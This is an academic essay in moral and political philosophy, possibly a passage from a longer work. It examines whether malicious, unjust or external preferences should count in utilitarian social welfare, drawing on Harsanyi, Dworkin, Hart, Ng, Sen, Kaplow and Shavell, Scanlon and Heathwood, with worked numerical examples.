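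Applying Harsanyi's filter requires knowing why participants paid to make others poorer, which is harder to determine. The experimenters had given some participants an arbitrary advantage, and richer players tended to lose more. Many of those who paid, especially the disadvantaged ones, seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had. One player may have enjoyed spoiling things while another wanted to correct a distribution they thought was unfair, and both could have made the same choices. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay to make others poorer, but the stakes were small and it doesn't show how much of this was due to ill will.

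### What the exclusion does to the theorem

It might seem that Harsanyi cannot both prove that moral value is a sum of everyone's utilities and then leave some satisfactions out. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the theorem assumes nothing about what well-being consists in. One can therefore replace each person's utility U with a filtered utility V, which represents what he would prefer with his antisocial preferences removed. If the filtered preferences satisfy the premises, then

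W = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ

and the proof goes through as before.

There is a price, however. Harsanyi recommended the Pareto premise as "very weak and hardly objectionable", and it was weak because nobody had to pass judgement on anyone's preferences. Suppose that a man wants to spit on the grave of an enemy who left no family, and nobody else minds. He prefers spitting and nobody prefers the opposite, so the original premise makes it morally better that he spits. If Harsanyi excludes the man's malice, it makes things no better. He therefore has to restrict the premise to preferences that have passed the filter, and a critic who wants a different filter need not accept his version. (Mongin (2017) thinks the principle is too broad for another reason, that people may agree in what they prefer while disagreeing about why.)

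The theorem also needs each person to have one consistent set of preferences left once the malicious ones are removed, and it isn't obvious that everybody does. Suppose a man values his golf club at 5 while it excludes Jews and at 2 when it admits them. If his prejudice were a separate pleasure, one could subtract 3 from the 5. But he may have come to enjoy the golf, the lunches and the conversation only because Jews are absent. Without the prejudice, he might value the club at 5 whoever belonged to it, or he might never have joined.

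Excluding sadistic preferences is harder to reconcile with Harsanyi's argument from equal chances. The millionaire must imagine having each person's tastes as well as that person's position. If he might turn out to be the sadist, he might enjoy what the sadist enjoys, and a rational chooser who wants the best prospects for himself will count that enjoyment. There may be a good moral reason to ignore it, but that reason doesn't come from the model, which was supposed to turn moral questions into questions of rational choice.

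So utilities can still be added up after some preferences are excluded, but the theorem doesn't determine which preferences to exclude. The proof would work equally well with utilities that left out every satisfaction Rawls considered unjust, provided that the remaining preferences were consistent.

### Dworkin on segregation and on Sarah's admirers

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's preferences about what they themselves get or do from their external preferences, which he defined as "preferences for assignment of goods and opportunities to others" (quoted in Ng 1999, *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*). Dworkin wanted to exclude all external preferences, whether hostile or kind.

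Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from somebody else's preference that he should have what he wants. The injustice is plainer when the preference is racist. If enough people want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient although a Black patient needs it more, counting their wishes may mean that the white patient gets it. The Black patient then loses because of what other people think he deserves, even though his own wish was fully counted.

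Dworkin used this to explain what was wrong with segregation at the University of Texas Law School, which refused to admit Heman Sweatt in the 1940s because he was Black. The school might have argued that segregation gave people in Texas more of what they wanted. For example, white students preferred white classmates, which looks like a preference about their own lives. But Dworkin thought that a white student would rarely have this preference unless he held Black people in contempt, so it depended on an external preference and was just as unfit to count. He concluded that where prejudice is strong, it influences so many personal preferences that nobody can separate them from external ones in practice. He took this as an argument for individual rights, which protect people from decisions that external preferences would otherwise be likely to settle.

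The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that counting external preferences does not count anything twice. A town that counts both the swimmer's wish and his admirer's wish counts two people's wishes, and if it ignores the admirer's, it undercounts him. Hart also denied that losing a vote because of other people's external preferences means a minority has been treated as inferior, since it may simply have been outnumbered. He thought the wrong in denying people an important liberty is the loss of the liberty itself, and that Dworkin was mistaken to locate it in an inequality.

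Hart was right about the arithmetic, so Dworkin needed a better argument than double counting. He gave one in a 1981 essay on the right to pornography. He first imagined a community whose constitution counts Sarah's preferences twice and everyone else's once, which is not a neutral way to add up preferences. He then imagined that the constitution treats everyone alike, but many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the community satisfies their wish, Sarah gets much the same advantage as before.

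Suppose Sarah wants the last theatre ticket with a strength of 4 and Tom wants it with a strength of 7. On these preferences alone, Tom should get it. Sarah also has 20 admirers, who each want her to have double weight with a strength of 0.2. Their preferences add 4 to her side, for a total of 8, so she gets the ticket. Counting them has given Sarah the double weight that she would not have under a neutral constitution. Dworkin compared the admirers with Nazis who want Jewish people's preferences to count for less. Both want a procedure that treats people as equals to implement the view that they are not equal. He thought that a utilitarian who has any reason to insist on equal weights also has a reason to ignore such preferences.

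Hart could still say that the admirers really do want this, and that they end up with less than they would otherwise have had. That is true, but each still has a full say about what he gets in his own life. Dworkin denies them a further say in how much other people count, and it is hard to see how anyone could grant that to everybody and still claim to treat people equally.

Dworkin's Sarah argument supports a narrower filter than the one he uses it to defend. Someone who wants strangers to have clean water, or a forest preserved for other people's grandchildren, isn't asking for those people's preferences to have extra weight. The argument gives a strong reason to exclude preferences about how much people count, but a weaker reason to exclude every preference about what other people get.

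### Harsanyi's later view and Ng's objection

Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), a chapter in a volume of essays on Hare. By 1992 he had extended his filter much further, writing in a footnote to the working paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that social utility should exclude all external preferences, kind as well as cruel.

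Harsanyi's exclusion of these preferences is surprising, because the same paper defends altruism at length. He argued that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's sake, not for the satisfaction it gives them, and he used such cases to show that people want more than their own happiness. On his account, a parent's wish for a child's success can therefore be part of the parent's own utility but have no place in the social sum, which includes the satisfaction of only some of each person's preferences.

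The 1992 paper does not supply the theory of legitimate interests that Harsanyi had wanted. In it, he said that one can criticise a person's preferences by only two standards: what the person would want if well informed, and the "morally protected interests" of other people. A slave's interest in freedom is presumably among these protected interests. But for Harsanyi, morality protects whatever interests the best moral code protects, and the best code is the one that produces the most social utility. To find that code, one must already have decided whether to count the slaveholder's income in social utility, so the slave's protected interest cannot be the reason for leaving it out.

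Ng, an economist who regarded himself as Harsanyi's follower, thought that excluding all external preferences failed to distinguish two things. A person may feel happy or sad about what happens to others, which Ng called minding, or may want something for them beyond any effect on his own feelings, which Ng called concern. Ng would count the feelings but not the concern.

He explained this with two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second cares about her own welfare and half as much about his:

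| | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | Total preference satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 + (7 + 1) = 10 |
| Option y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + (2 + 3) = 11 |

If society adds up preferences, it chooses y. Ng thought this was plainly a mistake, because total welfare is higher in x. Adding up preferences favors y only because the second person's generosity makes the first person's welfare count one and a half times, and she would be worse off as a result of caring about him.

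Economists told Ng that concern without feeling does not exist, because a person who makes a sacrifice must be happier for having made it. He replied with a story in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first sends you to a life of bliss and everybody else to hell. The second sends you to a very slightly less blissful life and gives everybody else a pleasant one. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt cannot spoil your bliss. Ng expected most people to press the second button, and they would not be doing it for their own happiness.

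His example about feelings was a drawing of lots to decide which of two people must die. One has no close friends, and the other has many loving relatives who would be miserable without her. Most people would hope that the second person survives. Her relatives' grief is suffering like any other, so counting it does not count her life twice.

Hart's complaint about undercounting is weaker against Ng than against Dworkin. If what matters is how well people's lives go, then people lose nothing when a concern that makes no difference to their own lives is left out. Ng accepted that he had given up on preferences and argued that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

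The same distinction applies to malice. Ng would exclude a cold wish for somebody's ruin that brings no pleasure, but he would count a sadist's pleasure. He held that feelings about others should count even where Dworkin would call the preference external, apart from practical difficulties and bad side effects. Ng would therefore count the misery of a segregationist who is truly miserable at the sight of a Black student. He set out to follow Harsanyi's reasoning to its conclusion, and it led him back to Bentham's view that all pleasure and suffering count.

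### Filtering what goes in and limiting what comes out

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin called the removal of preferences "laundering". He distinguished filtering the preferences that go into a social decision from limiting the decisions that may come out. For example, a society can refuse to count racist preferences, or it can count them but have a constitution that forbids racist laws. Goodin argued for filtering preferences, and thought that people do some of this filtering themselves when they have to defend their wishes in public.

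Constitutional limits and filters on preferences can give different results even when both rule out slavery. Suppose that a constitution has already freed the slaves, and the government can spend some money on either building schools or compensating the planters for the labour they have lost. Both policies are lawful, so a constitutional limit excludes neither, and the planters' wish for compensation counts like any other. A filter that had removed their claim to the labour would also remove this wish. But a filter doesn't guarantee that the remaining preferences will count against slavery. Most of the customers abroad who bought the slaves' cheap cloth bore them no ill will, and their wish for it was about what they themselves would wear. Neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's would remove that wish, though it could make the total favour slavery.

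Goodin also disputed Sen's claim that a filter must use information other than utility. In a remark that Chang quotes, he said that the reasons why people want things are "still very much information about individual utilities." Goodin has a point about the sadist, whose ill will is part of his desire. But even a full account of why a slaveholder wants his income would not show that it is unjust, because that depends on how he gets it.

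Egalitarians have a similar problem, which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen took up in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). Some of them believe that justice requires making people equally well off. Rawls's remark about a man who enjoys other people's lack of liberty seems to count against them, because it would be absurd to compensate such a man when he is deprived of his enjoyment. Cohen agreed that equality of welfare cannot survive this objection as it stands. But he thought that an egalitarian could retreat a short distance, to equality of *inoffensive* welfare, and keep most of the original idea. The objection gives no reason to abandon welfare altogether and equalise people's resources, for example. (Cohen did think that other objections, chiefly about people with expensive tastes, called for a larger change.)

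Even after this retreat, excluding unjust pleasures creates a problem for egalitarians. Suppose that two men each have a welfare of 10, and one of them gets 4 of his from bullying. If the bullying doesn't count, he has only 6, and an egalitarian who considers only the welfare that counts will want to bring him up to 10. The bully would then get 4 units of compensation and keep the pleasure of bullying. An egalitarian can avoid this by saying that the bully is owed nothing because he could have found other pleasures and chose not to. That reply fits Cohen's eventual view that people should have equal access to advantage, with allowance for their choices. A utilitarian doesn't face this particular difficulty, because he aims to maximize total welfare rather than equalize it.

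### Four preferences under three tests

Harsanyi, Dworkin and Rawls agree less often than one might expect about which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi's original filter excludes preferences that come from ill will, and Dworkin's excludes preferences about what other people get. Rawls excludes preferences that no one could satisfy without violating fair principles. Whether a preference fails this test depends on what satisfying it would require of others.

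| Preference | Harsanyi (1977) | Dworkin | Rawls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slaveholder wants the income from forced labour | Counts: he bears no ill will | Counts: he wants it for himself | Excluded: it requires slavery |
| A sadist wants another person to be in pain | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if he demands a victim; unclear if he only wishes |
| A parent wants a child to succeed | Counts | Excluded | Counts, unless it takes an unfair advantage |
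| A segregationist wants a white school | Excluded if he wants it out of hatred; unclear if out of habit | Excluded | Excluded: it denies others fair opportunity |

Only Rawls's test clearly excludes the slaveholder's wish. If the slaveholder is the mild man who inherited the estate, he would gladly accept a machine that did all the work and brought in the same money, and he would let the slaves go. The machine would be no use to the sadist, who wants somebody to suffer, or to the segregationist, who objects to who sits in the classroom. The slaveholder needs forced labour only because he has no such machine. He may regret the slaves' misery and wish them well in every way that doesn't cost him money.

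A defender of Dworkin might say that the slaveholder's preference is external because he wants the law to assign other people's labour to him. But by that test a job applicant's preference is external too, since he wants the law to assign an opportunity to him rather than to a rival. Hardly any preference for a scarce good would then be personal, and the filter would remove nearly everything. Dworkin would certainly have condemned slavery, but that condemnation follows from his principle that a government must treat everyone with equal concern and respect, not from the distinction between personal and external preferences.

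In the earlier example of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves, the total came to +30 in favour of slavery once the slaves were better fed. If none of the slaveholders is malicious and all want the money for themselves, neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's changes that total.

Adding 50 people in a neighbouring country who hate slavery on the slaves' behalf, with a strength of 1 each, brings the unfiltered total down to −20, so slavery loses. Harsanyi's original filter keeps their preferences, since they want the slaves to be free and have nothing against the slaveholders personally. Dworkin's filter removes them because they are preferences about what other people get, and so does the filter Harsanyi had adopted by 1992. Either filter brings the total back to +30.

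## 1970–2003: the conflict with unanimous preference

A preference filter can also reject an option that everyone prefers, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Economists normally assume that any reasonable rule will respect this principle. Harsanyi's filter came close to violating it in the case of the man who wanted to spit on his enemy's grave. Nobody else cared about the grave either way, so ignoring the man's preference conflicts only with the strong Pareto principle, which Harsanyi himself used as a premise.

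The conflict can also arise with benign preferences. Chang mentions environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. Suppose a woman counts the effort of sorting her rubbish as a loss of 2 and its benefit to other people as a gain of 3. Dworkin's filter removes the 3, because it comes from a preference about what others get, and leaves a loss of 2. By that calculation it would be better to stop her, although she wants to continue and nobody objects. Chang proposes counting a person's moral views fully in decisions about her own life and excluding them only when they would govern someone else's. This resolves the recycling case, but not cases where two people's wishes about each other agree.

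### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that the weak Pareto principle can conflict with even a tiny amount of personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a lewd reader might each read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than think of the other man enjoying it. The lewd reader wants to read it, but would rather have the prude squirm through it.

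| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now try to rank the three options for the two of them together:

1. If the choice is between the lewd reader reading the book and nobody reading it, only his own reading is at stake, so he should decide. It is better that he reads it.
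2. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude should decide. It is better that nobody reads it.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it. By the weak Pareto principle, that is better too.

Each option is now worse than one of the others, so there is no best option. Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule for ranking options can work for whatever preferences people have, give at least two people the final say over one private matter each, and satisfy the weak Pareto principle. The private matter can be as small as whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly.

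The conflict arises without adding up anyone's satisfactions, so a critic cannot blame utilitarian arithmetic. But each man prefers that the prude read the book, rather than the lewd reader, only because of what he wants for the other. If we count only what each man wants for himself, the lewd reader reads the book, the prude doesn't, and the circle disappears, but both men would prefer that the prude read it instead.

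Sen concluded that the Pareto principle was at fault, at least as a universal rule. Sen and Williams later argued that a man's wish about his own reading can matter more than a stronger wish about somebody else's, because he has a right to decide only what he reads himself. They noted that the economist James Mirrlees, who was friendlier to utilitarianism, was also willing to ignore some of the distress people feel about what others read, when they could decide not to feel it.

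In a 1976 article, Sen suggested that people might do some of this filtering themselves. A prude who respects other people's rights may still hate the thought of the lewd reader having the book, but not want that hatred to settle who gets it. Sen proposed a "conditional" Pareto principle, which applies only to the preferences that people want to have counted. One person who doesn't want such a preference counted is enough to break the circle, since step 3 needs both men's preferences. This is the least intrusive of the filters, because nobody else has to judge the prude's motives, but it does nothing about a prude who wants all his preferences counted.

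### Trading away the right to read

Some critics thought Sen had misunderstood liberty. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when they would all prefer the result. The prude could agree to read the book in return for the lewd reader's promise not to read it. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought the right to make such contracts was obviously among the most important liberal rights.

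Chang, who sides with Gibbard, goes through Sen's answers. One is that the lewd reader cannot be sure the prude will really read the book once he has it. Chang replies that this makes the bargain hard to carry out but no less desirable. Sen also complained that Gibbard always sacrifices rights when they conflict with unanimity. Gibbard does, but only when the people who hold the rights care more about something else.

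Sen's remaining answer was that a lewd reader who believes in minding his own business might refuse the bargain even though he would be happier with it. Chang says that such a reader does not prefer the bargain, all things considered, so the two men are no longer unanimous. Sen could reply that they still agree about what would make them happier, but a Pareto principle about happiness would then recommend an outcome that one of them has refused, and it is hard to see why a liberal should respect that. Chang's version is more attractive because it rests on what people would agree to, and merely knowing how the two men feel does not entitle an official to give the prude the book.

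Using a different idea of freedom may not avoid the theorem. On Philip Pettit's republican account, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this account is open to a version of the same paradox.

### The same numbers from a tax and from torture

Sen also made an argument against welfarism that does depend on how much people gain. It compares the case in which a poor person gains from a tax on a rich person with the case in which the poor person gains from torturing the rich one. The figures below are one possible set of numbers for these cases.

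| | Poor person | Rich person | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| The government taxes the rich person | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| The poor person tortures the rich person | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Someone who approves of the tax and disapproves of the torture ranks the tax first, no change second, and the torture last. A welfarist can't do this. The tax and the torture both produce welfare levels of 7 and 8, compared with 4 and 10 under no change, and a welfarist ignores how those levels came about. He must therefore rank both above no change or neither. Changing the method of combining the numbers doesn't help. If he ignores the total and looks only at the worse-off person, that person still has 7 in both cases.

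Even if we raise the tax until it hurts as much as the torture, the tax still seems better, so people don't seem to recoil from the torture just because they imagine a loss larger than 2. The case does not depend on cruelty either. Suppose the law lets the poor person make the rich one dig his fields without pay, and the poor person feels no ill will but wants the potatoes. If the gains and losses are again 3 and 2, neither welfarism nor Harsanyi's filter can distinguish this from the tax, but Rawls's test can.

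Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, took Rawls's remark about the man who enjoys other people's lack of liberty as an attack on welfarism in general. But he thought Rawls claimed more than he needed to by calling the pleasure wrong in itself. One can reject welfarism by disregarding the pleasure, or merely by counting it for less than an equally strong pleasure in food or work. Sen thought one would have to be "a bit of a kill-joy" to deny that every pleasure has some value. He denied only that equally intense pleasures must have equal weight.

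He also pointed out that many claims of justice are not about well-being. A woman who asks for the same pay as the men beside her can argue that she does the same work, without claiming to be worse off than they are. A slave might likewise complain that the master has taken his labour, whatever the effect on his welfare.

Counting unjust pleasures at a reduced rate is an alternative to excluding them, but the results differ when the pleasures are large. At half weight, the torturer's gain of 3 becomes 1.5, and the total for torture falls to 13.5, which is worse than no change. If he enjoyed it twice as much, the total would return to 15 and torture would again rank above no change. Chang makes the same point about persecution, where a large enough crowd of Nazis would overcome any discount short of exclusion. Sen's moderate position is enough to defeat welfarism, but it doesn't establish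 Rawls's conclusion that such gains can never justify anything.

### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell thought Sen had drawn the wrong lesson. If liberty conflicts with what everyone prefers, they would give up liberty as an independent principle. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2001) extended the conflict from liberty to every rule that gives weight to anything besides people's utilities.

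They consider a rule F that gives each complete description of the world a score. They assume that F is continuous with respect to at least one good that everyone wants, which means that a very small change in the amount of the good makes only a very small change in the score. The proof is short:

1. Suppose F does not depend only on utilities. Then there are two outcomes, y and z, in which everyone is equally well off, but F gives y the higher score. (If equal utilities always produced equal scores, F would depend only on utilities.)
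2. Start with z and give everyone a little more of the good. Call the result z⁺. Everyone is better off in z⁺ than in z, and therefore better off than in y.
3. F(z) is less than F(y) by some definite amount. By continuity, if the addition is small enough, it raises the score by less than that amount, so F(z⁺) is still less than F(y).
4. F therefore ranks y above z⁺, although everyone prefers z⁺. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

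Sen's pair illustrates this. Let y be the tax and z the torture, and let F be the total without the torturer's gain of 3, so that F(y) is 15 and F(z) is 12. Suppose that under z each person also gets a loaf of bread worth 0.1 to them. The poor person then has 7.1 and the rich one 8.1, so both prefer torture with bread to the tax. But the filtered total is 12.2, so the tax still ranks higher under F. The same holds for any amount of bread worth less than 1.5 to each of them.

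Even a rule that gives fairness very little weight can conflict with unanimous preference. A penalty of 0.001 for torture would produce a conflict, though only where very small amounts of bread were at stake. The proof does not cover a rule that gives fairness absolute priority, because its rankings are not continuous. The objection would still apply, since such a rule would never rank the torture higher, however much bread it brought, and so would reject unanimous preferences more often.

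Kaplow and Shavell had in mind rules that officials actually use, such as the rule that punishment should fit the crime. Two legal systems might leave everyone equally well off while only one gave criminals what they deserved. Anyone who prefers that system because it gives criminals what they deserve will sometimes choose it over another that everybody would like better. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that fairness should have no independent weight in judging policies. They would count any taste people have for fairness like any other taste, but they would also count the satisfaction of racist preferences.

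### Which assumption to give up

Chang tried to keep both fairness and the Pareto principle by giving priority to the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers an option, it is better. Principles of fairness apply only when preferences conflict and somebody wants the protection those principles offer. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), his reply to an earlier version of the proof, argues that Kaplow and Shavell can refute only theories that accept certain conditions, including continuity.

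The table shows the problem with giving up continuity. Suppose Chang wants to rank the tax first, no change second, and the torture last. If we add a crumb for each person to the torture, everyone prefers it to the tax, so it must rank above the tax and therefore above no change, which moves it from last place to first. Woo (2018) also found the original continuity assumption problematic, and proved the theorem again from a weaker one that prevents small errors in the description of an outcome from having large effects on its ranking. This weaker assumption is hard to reject if anyone is going to use the rule, since officials will inevitably make small mistakes about who has how much bread.

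Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a different objection in a comment on the 2001 paper. They accepted that the proof was valid for a single society with one fixed set of preferences. But social choice theorists, who study rules for turning individual preferences into collective ones, usually take welfarism to require that the same pattern of utilities get the same ranking in every possible society.

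In the earlier society, 90 slaveholders gain 2 each and 10 slaves lose 15 each. In a second society, with the same starting levels, a tax is introduced from which each of 90 poor people gains 2 and each of 10 rich people loses 15. A rule might count the slavery as wrong and the tax as right, yet never distinguish between two options within the same society if each person is equally well off under both. The proof compares options within one society, so it does not apply to this rule.

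The result can be extended to both societies through a hypothetical third, in which slavery and the tax are both possible and have exactly these effects. By the proof, the rule must give them the same verdict there, either approval or condemnation. If the ranking of slavery against free labour depends only on how people fare under those two systems, the verdict on slavery in the third society must also hold in the first. The same reasoning applies to the tax in the second society, so slavery and the tax must get the same verdict even in separate societies.

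This extension requires transitivity and independence. Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Independence means that the ranking of two options depends only on information about those two. The 2003 comment challenges both assumptions but not continuity.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title, agreed but called the point irrelevant because they had been arguing against principles that people actually hold, and those principles distinguish between options in a single society. Their reply seems right about unjust preferences. Someone who excludes slaveholders' gains wants to rank the tax above slavery in the third society too, and the comment gives no way to do that without violating the Pareto principle or giving up continuity.

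There is still a case for questioning independence. The rich man prefers torture with bread to the tax, but he would much rather have neither, since he would then have 10 instead of 8.1. He still has a complaint against torture even though he prefers it to the tax. Hare's free but poor people on Camaica likewise wanted to become slaves on Juba, but they would presumably have preferred to be free on Juba. If unanimity has authority because nobody is left with a complaint, we need to know what other options were possible before we can say whether people are unanimous in the way that matters.

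### Two spiteful neighbours

Two neighbours, Edith and Frank, hate each other. Each would gain 3 from seeing the other banned from the garden on Sundays and lose 1 from being banned.

| | Edith | Frank | Total | Total without spite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on Frank only | +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Ban on Edith only | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Ban on both | +2 | +2 | +4 | −2 |

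Both neighbours prefer a ban on both to no ban. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters remove the spite, which makes a ban on both the worst of the four options. This ranking conflicts directly with the Pareto principle, and the conflict does not depend on the bread. Unlike the rich man, the neighbours have no better option they could agree on, since each most wants a ban on the other alone.

Rawls's condition of reciprocity gives a different result from the filters. Edith demands that Frank stay out of his garden for her amusement, but she accepts the same demand from him, unlike a slaveholder, who refuses to accept from his slaves what he demands of them. If the neighbours get their ban, neither has a complaint against the other, so the argument from complaints gives no reason to exclude their satisfaction. A test based only on whether people would acknowledge each other's claims may therefore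 allow what a filter on motives forbids.

Rawls's full theory is stricter. The ban gives the neighbours equal liberty, but less than his first principle requires. People in the original position also choose principles without knowing their particular aims, and have to live under those principles afterwards. They would have good reason to refuse a permanent law, because Edith might turn out not to hate Frank and then lose 1 every Sunday for nothing, or a third neighbour with no grudges might move in. But if Edith and Frank simply agree that each will stay indoors as long as the other does, they break no fair principle, and their preferences are spiteful without being unjust.

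One objection to respecting their agreement is that it isn't really unanimous. It combines two bans, each opposed by the person it restricts. Mongin's worry about people who prefer the same thing for different reasons applies here, since Edith wants the agreement in order to spoil Frank's Sundays and Frank wants it in order to spoil hers. But ordinary trade has the same structure. A man who buys a bicycle would also like to keep his money, and the shop would also like to keep the bicycle. If the neighbours' bargain is worse than an ordinary trade, it must be because of what they are trading.

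Ignoring what the neighbours are trading for is also a problem. Vallentyne observes that nearly everyone has some suspect attitudes, such as envy or a wish to meddle, so a theory that ignores all the welfare these attitudes produce ignores things people care about. He also thinks that taking such welfare at face value gives it too large a role. The neighbours' agreement is a good reason to leave them alone, because stopping them would mean overruling both of them about their own Sundays. But the weak Pareto principle also implies that the ban makes things *better*, which is harder to accept.

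Suppose Edith and Frank don't trust each other and ask the town for a warden, who would cost the taxpayers 1 each Sunday. If spite counts like any other preference, the warden produces a gain of 4 for a cost of 1, and the town has a strong reason to pay. The taxpayers could reasonably answer that Edith and Frank may stay indoors if they like, but that nobody else has any reason to help them spite each other. Since the taxpayers object, the preference for a warden is no longer unanimous, and the Pareto principle cannot settle whether the town should pay. One can therefore respect an agreement without thinking that the satisfaction it brings is worth promoting.

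Kaplow and Shavell would say that a filter that rejects the ban leaves both neighbours worse off. That is true if being better off means getting more of what one prefers. But if keeping Frank indoors does not improve Edith's life, she loses 1 from the ban and gains nothing, and the same is true of Frank, so they would unanimously want a ban that harms them both.

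## From 1975: whether satisfying an unjust desire benefits the person

Whether Edith is better off for keeping Frank indoors is a question about well-being, and so is whether a slaveholder's income makes his life go better. Someone who thinks that an unjust preference counts may mean any of three things:

1. Satisfying it is good for the person who has it.
2. Satisfying it makes the outcome better.
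3. Other people have a reason to satisfy it.

A preference utilitarian accepts all three. In *Preferences*, Fehige and Wessels (1998) said they believed that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", though they knew that some people now thought this old-fashioned. If both claims are true, satisfying any of the slaveholder's desires adds to the welfare that everyone morally ought to promote.

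Rawls's argument from complaints bears most directly on the third claim, since it concerns what legislators have reason to do for the slaveholder's sake. It bears less securely on the second, because the slaveholder's having no complaint doesn't show that satisfying his desire has no value. It doesn't bear on the first, because a slave may well complain that the slaveholder lives comfortably at his expense, and he would hardly be denying that the slaveholder benefits.

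Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants can therefore still agree with Rawls, by denying the second claim or the third. A utilitarian can't deny only the third, because he thinks a better outcome always gives people a reason to bring it about. He has to deny the second and give up welfarism, though he can keep his account of well-being.

### Strong preferences and strong claims

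In *Preference and urgency*, the American philosopher Scanlon (1975) argued that people don't judge one another's claims by the strength of the preferences behind them. He called a standard for comparing benefits and losses subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it relies on anything else. He thought subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive answers about which claims are urgent.

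Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon wrote that this man's claim to help with the monument need not be as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from others. Bruenig quotes this passage to disagree with it.

Suppose the man wants the monument with a strength of 8 and better food with a strength of 5, and his neighbours can spare one day's work. A preference utilitarian would have them work on the monument. Scanlon thought the man's claim to food could still be stronger. One objection is that the man himself would choose the monument over the food, so his neighbours would be helping him in a way he likes less. One answer is that being free to give up his own dinner for his god doesn't entitle him to ask other people to give up theirs.

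This point concerns the third claim. Scanlon could grant that the monument would improve the man's life more than the food would. He also allowed that the man might have some claim to help with a project he cares about so much, so the monument still counts, though for less. The monument also involves no injustice.

Urgency doesn't separate just claims from unjust ones either. A slaveholder whose only food comes from fields that his slaves work has an urgent interest in eating. If we look only at what he needs, his interest in keeping the slaves seems weighty, though on Rawls's test it gives him no claim to their labour. Scanlon's distinction therefore only partly supports Rawls. It allows how much someone wants a thing to differ widely from how much others owe it to him, but we still need fair principles to determine when they owe him nothing.

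Scanlon admitted that the case for objective standards seemed to him inconclusive and possibly circular. Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, describes Scanlon's urgent interests as those whose effect on our well-being changes what support other people owe us. If that is what "urgent" means, it would be circular to explain why people owe the hungry man food by saying that his hunger is urgent.

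Porter objects that Scanlon uses "urgent" to mean little more than "important". A government that condemns an ally's use of torture after months of hesitation has done the right thing, but too late. Porter thinks the response came too late because urgent reasons require people to stop considering certain other reasons, such as the value of the alliance. A parliament that knew slavery was unjust but spent a year estimating the planters' losses before freeing anyone would be open to the same criticism.

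### Heathwood's contented terrorist

Many philosophers reject the idea that getting what one wants is always good for one, because people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defended a very simple version of the idea against this objection. On this version, a satisfied desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare, a frustrated desire subtracts its intensity, and the welfare in a life is the total:

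welfare = intensity of satisfied desires − intensity of frustrated desires

Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, and a person must still want the thing while getting it.

Suppose a thirsty man drinks from a river, unaware that it is polluted. His desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness that follows frustrates other desires with a total intensity of 20. His total is −15 if he drinks and −5 if he stays thirsty, so the theory correctly implies that drinking makes him worse off. Heathwood argued that most cases of this kind don't count against the theory, because the satisfaction has bad effects but isn't bad in itself. Up to the moment before the illness begins, the man is better off if he drinks than if he stays thirsty.

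That reply doesn't help with a desire that brings its owner nothing but success. Heathwood took from Fred Feldman the case of a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and spends his life getting his wish. The theory implies that this man is well off. Heathwood thought this was correct, and that people resist it because they read too much into it. It doesn't imply that his being well off is a good thing, or that anyone should let him carry on. People also judge lives by virtue, dignity and achievement, and his life may be very bad by those standards.

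He also argued that the terrorist's success is so maddening partly because a horrible man is doing well. Someone who denied that the terrorist was doing well would have trouble explaining that part of our anger.

Heathwood thought that a person's welfare gives that person a reason to act. He accepted that the terrorist has reason to do what he does, which many readers will find too generous. But he doubted that one person's welfare, by itself, gives everybody else a reason to promote it. On his view, others have such a reason only if the resulting state of affairs is good. That could depend on whether people deserve what they are enjoying, and perhaps on whether their enjoyment comes from something base. This is close to the position described above, in which a desire theorist accepts the first claim but not the second.

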